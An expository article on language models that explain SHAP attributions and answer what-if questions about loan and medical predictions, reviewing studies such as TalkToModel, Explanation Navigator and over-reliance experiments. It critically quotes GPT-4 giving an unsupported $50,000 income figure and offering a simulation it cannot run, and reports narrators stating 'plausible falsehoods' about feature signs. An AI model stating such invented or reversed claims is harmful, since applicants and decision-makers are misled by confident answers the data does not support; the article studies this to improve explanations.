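The applicant first asks why the bank denied the loan. The answer lists the four features in the right order, with the right signs and numbers. It also says that the scores are based on "similar past applications", but nothing in the set-up supports this. Unlike Counterfactual SHAP, ordinary SHAP doesn't single out similar people for comparison.

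If these are the model's only features, the scores mean that its output for her is 0.65 below the baseline average. The set-up gives neither that average nor the decision threshold, so the scores don't show how close she came to approval.

She then asks what would happen if she had a higher income. The answer has five sentences.

| What the sentence states | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| A higher income would probably make income's SHAP value less negative or even positive, which could improve the evaluation | General knowledge about lending |
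| At about $50,000, income's contribution might be close to 0 or above, making the model less confident in the denial | A guess that only the model could confirm |
| The outcome would still depend on how other factors, such as credit score and debt, interact with the higher income | General knowledge; whether they interact depends on the model |
| Improving several factors generally has more effect than improving one | General knowledge |
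| The bank can run a simulation for a specific income | Access to the model |

The scores support the answer's premise that an income of $28,000 counted against her. But a negative score doesn't mean that every higher income would do better, so they don't support the first sentence. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant for whom the only change in income that would have changed the decision was a decrease. The first sentence also predicts a SHAP value, but she asked about her loan. If features interact, a higher income could raise the score for income and lower the scores for other features.

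The $50,000 figure isn't in the set-up. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is 0 when the feature equals its average, so GPT-4 may in effect have guessed that the model is roughly linear and that the average applicant earns about $50,000. Both guesses are reasonable, but even if they are right, the total would rise only from −0.65 to −0.40, which may not be enough for approval.

The third sentence is a useful caveat because it discourages the applicant from treating $50,000 as a promise. But it covers only the other features, and the effect of income itself is also unknown.

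The fourth sentence is often true, but it is false in another of Bello and colleagues' examples, in which the applicant has the same credit score and income, and six years of employment. The decision tree in that example denies anyone with a credit score below 600 and approves everyone else who earns more than $40,000 or has worked for at least two years. Raising only the credit score to 600 would get the applicant approved, and without that change the applicant would be denied even with a higher income and longer employment.

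SHAP values for this tree can look much like those in the conversation. Suppose the baseline is a single approved applicant with a credit score of 650, an income of $60,000 and one year of employment. If approval counts as 1 and denial as 0, the denied applicant's SHAP values are −0.83 for credit score, −0.33 for income and +0.17 for employment. The signs and order are the same as in the conversation, so a language model could easily give the same answer about $50,000, even though no income would be high enough to get this applicant the loan.

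The offer of a simulation is the most useful part of the answer, because a simulation would settle the question. But the offer only helps if the system can run the bank's model, and nothing in the set-up lets GPT-4 do that. Bello and colleagues' remaining example avoids this problem because the model supplies the what-if answer, a changed application that it would approve, with a credit score of 600 and an income of $40,000. GPT-4 only has to put this into words.

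Some working systems also rely on a language model to answer questions from SHAP values. In *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability*, Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that explains predictions of battery health. It uses a version of Llama 2 that they trained further on texts about batteries and SHAP, and it receives the prediction and its SHAP values with every question. The researchers want it to draw inferences that go beyond these numbers. In a survey, 61 people rated its explanations above a SHAP chart and above those of a chatbot without the extra training. The survey covered clarity, interpretability and effort, so it doesn't show whether the inferences were correct, and the researchers acknowledge that the chatbot sometimes hallucinated. Uploading data triggers a new prediction, so a user could get a reliable what-if answer by uploading the same data with one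 value changed.

### Two models with the same score for income

The guess about $50,000 can be wrong even if no features interact. Suppose the bank's model is one of two additive models that differ only in how they use income. Model A adds 0.01 for every $1,000 of income. Model B adds 1.0 if income is above $60,000 and nothing otherwise. The people in the baseline earn $53,000 on average, and a quarter of them earn more than $60,000.

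Subtracting what income adds on average from what $28,000 adds gives the same SHAP value for both models:

$$\phi_A = 0.28 - 0.53 = -0.25, \qquad \phi_B = 0 - 0.25 = -0.25.$$

The effects of a higher income are very different.

| New income | Change in A's output | New SHAP value in A | Change in B's output | New SHAP value in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | +0.22 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.25 |
| $65,000 | +0.37 | +0.12 | +1.00 | +0.75 |

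GPT-4's sentence about $50,000 is right for model A, where income's contribution would be close to 0, but wrong for model B, where the applicant could earn $22,000 more without changing the output.

The income she needs also depends on how far she is from approval. If she is 0.2 short, she needs $48,000 under model A and more than $60,000 under model B. If she is 0.5 short, she needs $78,000 under model A but still only has to exceed $60,000 under model B. The score of −0.25 therefore doesn't show which model would require a lower income for approval.

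Other figures that often accompany SHAP values wouldn't help. Adding 0.28 to all of model B's outputs would give it the same average as model A and the same output for this applicant, without changing any of the scores. Knowing what everyone in the baseline earns wouldn't help either, because both models use the same baseline.

### Why a more capable narrator has the same problem

A narrator's answer can depend only on its prompt and on what it learned in training. If the prompt contains the same scores for models A and B, the narrator has no basis for giving different answers, although the correct answers are 0.22 and 0. Any single number it gives will be wrong by at least 0.11 for one of the models. Even a narrator that reasons better about the scores can't recover a difference they don't contain. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem uses the same argument.

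The baseline determines how the information is lost. If the baseline is a single person who earns $53,000, SHAP runs the model only on incomes of $28,000 and $53,000. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) notes that Shapley values don't depend on a model's behavior at inputs the method never uses, so the model's output at $50,000 could be anything. If the baseline is a large set of past applicants, SHAP may well run the model on incomes near $50,000, but it reports only an average, and nobody can work out the individual results from that.

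Knowledge of lending can still improve the guess. Most lenders' models presumably favor higher incomes, so a narrator might reasonably think model A is more typical than model B. If nine out of ten models with this score were like A, always giving A's answer would be right 90% of the time. But the narrator couldn't tell which models were like B, and would be wrong about all of them.

The applicant probably already expects a higher income to help. An answer based on the same expectation adds little when the model is typical, and makes her more confident in a mistake when the model is unusual, which is when she most needs an explanation.

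An explanation can also seem good when it draws little on attribution scores. In *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), three language models wrote explanations of household electricity forecasts. Some received SHAP or LIME scores, while others received only the forecast, the input features and the forecasting model's typical errors. Two language models then rated the explanations out of 5. The average rating was 4.28 with SHAP or LIME and 4.24 with neither, and including SHAP or LIME scores significantly affected only the ratings of relevance to experts. Much of what makes an explanation read well evidently comes from context and general knowledge.

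### Checking a narrative against the SHAP table

Musicco, Danese and colleagues warn in *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) that narratives written directly from attributions can contain unsupported claims and confuse attribution with causation. Researchers can detect some of these errors automatically with a method from *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024). A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP values and records each feature's stated rank, sign of effect and value. A program then compares these records with the original table.

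The system's first answer in the loan conversation would pass this test. It ranks credit score first and income second, says that both counted against the applicant, and gives the correct values of 580 and $28,000. It also gets debt and employment length right.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, applied the checks to 100 predictions about subjects such as exam results, credit risk and strokes. A version of the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote a narrative describing the four most important features for each prediction. It stated 90.0% of ranks, 95.8% of signs and 99.0% of values correctly, and 31 of the 100 narratives had at least one error. Its usual error rate is probably lower, because He and Martens generated four sets of narratives and chose the worst to leave more room for improvement.

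Language models then revised the narratives in response to the errors found. In the best version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, only three narratives still had errors afterward. Asking another language model to suggest improvements to the writing made the results worse, leaving 25 or 28 faulty narratives, depending on the design. Some of its suggestions reversed a feature's stated effect to make the narrative more plausible.

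In a longer experiment, five language models each revised the 100 narratives for up to ten rounds. Of the 500 final narratives, 27 still failed the checks, but He and Martens attribute 23 of those failures to the checker misreading ambiguous wording. Language models can therefore report the contents of a SHAP table almost perfectly when given specific feedback.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five narrators without revision. Each explained 400 unfavorable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission, using the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows how often their statements were correct when the prompts included personal details such as sex or age.

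| Narrator | Values | Signs | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrator presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the German credit data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favor, but GPT-4o mini never described it that way. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always helped, yet GPT-4o mini said the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. He and Martens found a similar error, in which the narrator described a student's lack of family support as a disadvantage although it had raised the predicted chance of passing.

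In all these cases, the correct sign was in the prompt, but the narrator gave the sign people would normally expect instead. More expensive narrators rarely did this, and newer ones will probably do it even less. But the prompt doesn't contain the answer to a what-if question, so even a narrator that never misreports a sign has to base its answer on what would normally be expected.

The checks can't detect a wrong what-if answer, because the SHAP table contains nothing to compare it with. Suppose a narrative reports every rank, sign and value correctly, then adds that an income of $50,000 would bring the applicant closer to approval. It would pass all three checks for both model A and model B, although the claim about income is false for model B. Omitting a feature's value doesn't lower the score either, because He and Martens count an unstated value as correct.

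The method does collect some of the claims that narrators add, because the second language model also records any assumption about why a feature had its effect, in a form that someone could check later. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to assess these assumptions using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. So did He and Martens, who found the results uninformative. Even a better measure of plausibility couldn't test the claim about $50,000. The claim is equally plausible whichever model the bank uses, so testing it requires running the model.

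### What a narrator can say with only the scores

A narrator can always explain that the score means an income of $28,000 lowered the output by 0.25 compared with the baseline. If the model is also known to be additive, the narrator can answer one kind of what-if question. Replacing the applicant's income with that of a person chosen at random from the baseline would raise the output by 0.25 on average. This is true for both models, although model B's output would rise by 1.0 in one case out of four and otherwise stay the same.

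A narrator with more information about the model can give a conditional answer. If it is given the average income of $53,000, it can say that $50,000 would add 0.22, provided the model is linear in income. If the bank confirms that a higher income never lowers the model's output, the narrator can say that a raise wouldn't hurt her chances, but not that it would improve them.

The narrator can also offer a guess from general knowledge, as long as it makes clear that the guess doesn't come from the scores. A number such as $50,000 needs particular care, because the applicant could easily mistake it for a figure from the bank's model. The narrator can also explain how to find the answer. It should offer to run a simulation only if it can, as some assistants can. Otherwise, it should tell the applicant what to ask the bank.

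A language model could therefore answer the applicant: "Your income counted against you, but the scores don't show what would happen if it were higher. Lenders usually prefer higher incomes, so an increase may help, but I don't know how this bank's model would respond. You could find out by asking the bank to rerun your application with a specific income and everything else unchanged."

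## Assistants that say what an explanation cannot answer, or run the model instead

A narrator that has only SHAP values can at best tell a rejected applicant to ask the bank for a simulation, but an assistant connected to the bank's model can run one. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues present such an assistant, which also explains why the SHAP chart couldn't answer the question. They added this step because, in their interviews, people who received the right information often kept their mistaken reading of the original explanation.

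The nine people they interviewed had all applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. They saw the profile of an applicant called Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. A small neural network with six features, trained on the HELOC data, had given him a score of 31 out of 100, and he needed 50. The interviewees looked at a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. For each, they had to answer four questions from that explanation alone:

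- Which three features had the biggest effect on the score?
- Did a certain feature help or hurt?
- Would increasing that feature raise or lower the score?
- What could Alex change to reach 50?

A SHAP chart answers the first two questions, and the interviewees generally got those right. But four of the nine also took the sign and size of a score to show how the output would respond if the feature changed. One reasoned that because three features had negative scores, their values must be too low and Alex should increase them. This reasoning can fail even for a linear model, where a negative score can mean that a helpful feature is too low or that a harmful one is too high. One of Alex's features was the percentage of his available credit he had already used, which most lenders would presumably not want him to increase.

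The other explanations led to similar mistakes. Seven interviewees assumed that the features changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine judged importance from the ICE curves. All nine also thought they could add up the effects shown on separate ICE curves to work out what Alex should do. Xuan and colleagues class this question as one that ICE curves can answer, but the effects add up only if the features don't interact. The two faults in the earlier loan example do interact, so adding up their effects would give the wrong output.

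The interviewees then saw all three explanations on a dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. Many relied on one favorite explanation for everything. One had ranked the features using the ICE curves, and took the SHAP chart's apparent agreement as proof that this method was valid. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

Finally, they used a chatbot that matched each question to a suitable explanation. One person still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones, even after reading about SHAP. Another still wanted to judge importance from the ICE curves.

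Nine people are a small sample, and none of these persistent mistakes involves reading a SHAP sign as a direction for change. But the mistakes do suggest a reason the right information may not be enough. Nobody had told the interviewees what was wrong with their first inference.

### From the question to an explanation that answers it

Research on teaching has found that people give up a misconception more readily if a text names it, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative. Xuan and colleagues designed their assistant to do the same. Suppose someone is looking at a SHAP chart and asks whether having fewer loans would raise their score. The assistant, which uses GPT-5.1, takes four steps:

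1. It identifies what the person wants to know, in this case the effect of changing a feature.
2. It compares this with a stored description of the chart, which covers the chart's purpose, how the software produces it and what nobody can conclude from it.
3. It explains the mismatch. A SHAP chart compares the applicant's current details with those of an average applicant, so it explains the current score but doesn't predict what would happen if the details changed.
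4. It supplies an explanation that does answer the question, such as an ICE curve for the number of loans, and explains why this one is suitable.

If the chart already contains the answer, the assistant skips the last two steps and answers directly.

The researchers wrote the descriptions GPT-5.1 uses, so it doesn't have to infer the limits of SHAP. Ordinary code, rather than GPT-5.1, runs the model to produce the numbers and draws the charts. One tool recalculates the score after any set of changes, so the assistant can also answer questions about several features at once.

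The assistant can still choose the wrong tool. In a later study, people asked it 1,251 questions. Xuan and colleagues checked 100 of these and found that it had chosen an appropriate tool for 83. For some of the other 17, it may have accurately answered a question the person hadn't asked.

### Whether people learned the limits of a SHAP chart

That later study recruited 316 participants online. Half worked with SHAP charts and half with ICE curves, and each half was split into three groups. The first group saw only the explanation and a brief note about what it showed. The second used a version of the assistant that stopped after the third step, so it stated the limits of the explanation but didn't supply another one. The third used the full assistant. People with an assistant had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

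Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without an assistant. For SHAP, four were about which features had mattered most and whether a feature had helped or hurt, which the chart shows. The other six were about the effect of increasing a feature, the single change that would bring the score to 50, and whether a feature was the most important for all applicants. The chart doesn't show these, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

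| | SHAP, all questions | SHAP, answerable | SHAP, unanswerable | ICE, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 49.3% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits stated | 61.5% | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full assistant | 76.0% | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who saw only the SHAP chart recognized 28.7% of the unanswerable questions, about what random guessing would give (27.8%). The full assistant more than doubled this figure. Scores on the answerable questions also rose, so the assistant didn't simply teach people to choose "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered those scores.

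The overall SHAP scores don't quite match the scores for the two kinds of question. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the overall scores should be 44.3% for the explanation alone and 71.6% for the full assistant. The improvement is about 27 points on either calculation.

Some of the difference between the groups may have come from practice for the test. The groups with an assistant had instructions to find out what the chart could and couldn't show. One suggested question was whether a better on-time payment rate would raise the applicant's score, which is very close to one of the test questions. The group without an assistant had no such preparation.

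The study also had no group whose chatbot supplied a suitable explanation without stating the limits of the first one, so the only evidence that a suitable explanation alone isn't enough comes from the nine interviews. Because the results combine three kinds of unanswerable question, they don't show how many people stopped treating the sign of a SHAP score as a guide to which way to change a feature.

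When the assistant only stated the limits of the SHAP chart, people rated the chart as less detailed than people who saw it alone did, probably because they had become more aware of what was missing. The rating recovered with the full assistant.

### When "cannot tell" is too cautious

When people given a SHAP chart are asked on the test what would happen if a feature increased, "higher" counts as a wrong answer. This is fair as a judgment about the chart, since the question begins "Based on this explanation". But someone who answers "higher" may have misread the chart or may just have used common sense. If the feature were the on-time payment rate, for example, most people would expect a lender's model to score applicants higher for paying on time, and they would usually be right.

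A SHAP score can also be evidence about the effect of a change without being conclusive. Suppose a feature has a negative score and the applicant's value is below average. If the model is linear, increasing the feature is certain to raise the output. If the model can be arbitrarily nonlinear, the score may predict the direction no better than chance. A reader who thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is close to linear should therefore put the chance of a rise at about 90% (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5). An assistant that answers only "cannot tell" or "higher" leaves out this probability.

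The estimate depends on what the reader believes about the model and on knowing the average, and the score provides neither. A test could ask people for a probability and what their confidence is based on, which would separate those who misread the chart from those who made a sensible guess. The right response also depends on the explanation method. In the furniture-price experiment by Chen and colleagues, the sign of a LIME score nearly always gave the correct direction, so "cannot tell" would have been a poor answer.

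For someone who can run the model, "cannot tell" is mainly a reason to do so. An applicant who has only a printed chart may have to act on a guess, so "probably higher" is more useful to them than "cannot tell", as long as they know it is a guess.

### Turning a question into a small program

Systems that run a model in response to typed questions existed before the current generation of chatbots. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe one that translates each question into a short program. One question in their user study was how likely the model would consider patient 293 to have diabetes if the patient's body mass index (BMI) fell by five. In TalkToModel's notation, this becomes roughly

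`likelihood(change(filter(dataset, id, 293, =), bmi, 5, decrease))`

The program selects the patient, lowers the BMI and runs the model on the result. TalkToModel then inserts the new probability into a prewritten sentence.

A language model, T5, translates the user's question into a program. Slack and colleagues trained it on pairs of questions and programs, usually 20,000 to 40,000 for each dataset, which they generated from 687 templates. As T5 writes a program, the system blocks anything that would break the rules of the notation. It also allows only feature names from the dataset and, for numeric features, numbers from the question. T5 therefore always produces a valid program, although it may not be the one the user meant.

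To test T5, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and had crowd workers rephrase them. The largest version of T5 produced exactly the right program for 63.5% of questions about German credit data, 66.4% of those about reoffending and 76.8% of those about diabetes. When the program needed a structure that hadn't appeared in training, accuracy was between 24% and 51%.

If a system mistranslates a what-if question, it can produce a number that is correct for a different change. TalkToModel reduces this risk by repeating the change in its reply. For example, it reports that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of patients over 30, and for 69.9% "with age greater than 30.0 and bmi is increased by 10.0". A user who had meant a decrease in BMI could notice the mistake.

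In the user study, 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning professionals worked on five questions with TalkToModel and five with a point-and-click dashboard. The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel, and 91.8% of those answers were correct. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7%, and 66.1% of those answers were correct. Overall, they got about 79% of all questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The professionals gave no wrong answers with TalkToModel, but 37.5% of their answers with the dashboard were wrong. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

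These results provide little evidence about what-if questions, because each set of five questions included only one. People made nearly half of their mistakes with the dashboard on two questions about the most important features, where they had to find the right tab and select the right patient. TalkToModel's main advantage in this study seems to have been that it made information easier to find.

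TalkToModel still uses attributions to explain why the model made a prediction. To choose between SHAP and several versions of LIME, it makes small changes to the features each method ranks highest and picks the method whose top features change the output most. This favors features that matter near the input, but it doesn't show whether they raise or lower the output.

### Newer assistants that choose among tools

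More recent systems replace the specially trained translator with a general language model that can call tools. *ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) creates some of these tools automatically from the code of the model being explained. One tool is that model's prediction function, which the assistant runs to answer what-if questions. Before running anything, ECHO shows the user a plan that lists the tools to be used, their order and the reasons for choosing them. The user can edit the plan to correct a misunderstanding before seeing a convincing number, but this helps only people who can follow the plan.

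Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, tested how much TalkToModel's language component matters by replacing it with a small tool-calling language model. They kept the diabetes model and the explanation methods. Thirty people without technical training used both versions. They answered 92.1% of questions correctly with the new version and 59.0% with the original, and needed about half as many messages per correct answer. TalkToModel's accuracy was much lower than in the original TalkToModel study, perhaps because some of the new questions required several turns of conversation. In one example, TalkToModel misinterpreted "it" in a follow-up question.

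The new version needs no training on each dataset, and it asks the user for details it can't find in the conversation. But it writes its own replies, and in two tests between 6% and 9% of them didn't accurately reflect what the tool had returned, a problem that prewritten sentences largely avoid.

In another test, the language model chose the right function for 86% of single questions. The test didn't check whether it passed the right values to that function, which matters a lot for what-if questions. If someone asks about an income of $40,000, a prediction for $50,000 doesn't answer the question.

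Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a reply can match a tool's output perfectly even when that output is misleading. An assistant that responds to a what-if question by accurately reporting SHAP values would pass their faithfulness test without answering the question.

### More explanation, more agreement with the model

An assistant can make a model easier to question and also make people too ready to accept the model's decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants made a first decision on each applicant, then saw the model's prediction and could change their minds. The model was right 70% of the time.

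One group saw no explanations. The others could use the same five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool that reran the model on an edited application. They used either a dashboard, a chatbot with buttons, a similar chatbot that also asked them to compare their own reasons with the model's, or a GPT-4 chatbot that accepted any question.

| | No explanations | Dashboard | Buttons | Buttons and own reasons | GPT-4 |
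|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first decision when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final decision was correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

All four groups with explanations agreed with the model more often, including when they had been right and the model was wrong. The effect was strongest with GPT-4. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because people also accepted more of the model's correct advice. With the button chatbot, they switched to the model's answer in 60% of cases where they had been wrong and the model was right, compared with 35% without explanations.

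The second row of the table is based on few decisions, because the model was wrong about only three of the ten applicants. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan. Even so, the difference between having explanations and not having them is large.

They suggest that the explanations led people to overestimate how well they understood the model. The GPT-4 group was worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the features that SHAP ranked highest. The study doesn't show how much the tool for rerunning the model contributed to over-reliance, but there is little reason to expect such a tool to prevent it. An accurate what-if answer shows what the model would decide about a different application. That is what an applicant needs to know, but a loan officer needs to know whether the decision is right, and a model that responds sensibly to every change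 can still be wrong about the person.

Xuan and colleagues didn't measure reliance, so it is unclear whether stating the limits of an explanation would make people more cautious about the model's decisions. Slack and colleagues warn that a system like TalkToModel could give people without technical expertise a false sense of trust.

### What running the model leaves open

Running the model once gives its exact output for one changed input, but it is often hard to decide which input to try. Three of Alex's features were his on-time payment rate, the months since his last late payment and the months since his last credit application. If he pays every bill on time for a year and doesn't apply for credit, all three will change. An assistant that changes only the payment rate will correctly report the model's output for that input, but Alex is unlikely ever to have such a record.

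It could change all three together, but someone would have to supply the new values. For credit records, this may only take arithmetic. It is harder for the patient whose BMI falls by five, because losing weight may also affect blood glucose, another of the model's features. Estimating that effect requires medical knowledge that the diabetes model does not contain.

The changed input may also be unlike anything in the training data. One question in the TalkToModel study involved raising a patient's glucose by 100 and BMI by 3. The model returns a probability for any such combination, even if no real patient has similar values. That probability is still what this model would output, but an equally accurate model trained on the same data might give a very different one.

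An assistant could look for real cases that resemble the changed input and warn the user if there are none. Xuan and colleagues' assistant has a tool for finding similar applicants, but the tool starts from an applicant already in the data, not from a changed version of that applicant.

Some questions are too vague to run through the model. "What if I earned more?", for example, doesn't give an amount. The assistant can ask for one, as Nguyen and colleagues' version does, or show an ICE curve, which covers every amount. It could also choose an amount itself, as GPT-4 chose $50,000 in the loan dialogue, but an assistant with access to the model could run it at that figure and tell the applicant that it chose the figure. "What if I were better with money?" is harder, because someone must first decide which features it refers to.

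One run also shows the model's output only for the input used. It takes further runs to check, for example, whether the model would still approve an applicant who saved more than the amount tested or who applied a year later.

### Printing the limits on the explanation

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should work out such limits in advance and state them on an "explanation card". In one of their examples, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses a loan to someone without savings, and the counterfactual explanation is to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that this advice also holds for larger savings, but only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition few applicants would guess. Housing and other loans make no difference, while a change in job or number of dependents might.

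Their card for SHAP addresses the misleading plot described earlier, in which the SHAP value for age rose with age although one patient's predicted risk fell. The card shows the SHAP values of the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. The provider also varies the age of each of these patients, runs the model and records how much the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the plot mark the largest and smallest changes at each age. These lines show a doctor whether she can use the plot to estimate the effect of a different age on the prediction, which she can do only if they are close together.

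The card's lines come from running the model, so they answer the what-if question with the same kind of evidence as an ICE curve. The SHAP values show how much age contributes to the current prediction, which the lines don't show.

Günther and colleagues want providers, rather than users, to be responsible for preventing misreadings. They argue that cards could help providers comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. For many of these systems, the requirement applies from December 2027.

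Xuan and colleagues argue instead that an assistant should mention only the limit that affects the question someone has just asked, because a full list would force people to work out which items matter to them. Their results give some reason to doubt that stating limits is enough, since people who were told the limits still missed about half of the unanswerable SHAP questions. But an explanation card also gives the range of changes over which its advice holds. In that respect it is closer to the full assistant, which told people what a chart couldn't show and then gave them something that could answer their question.
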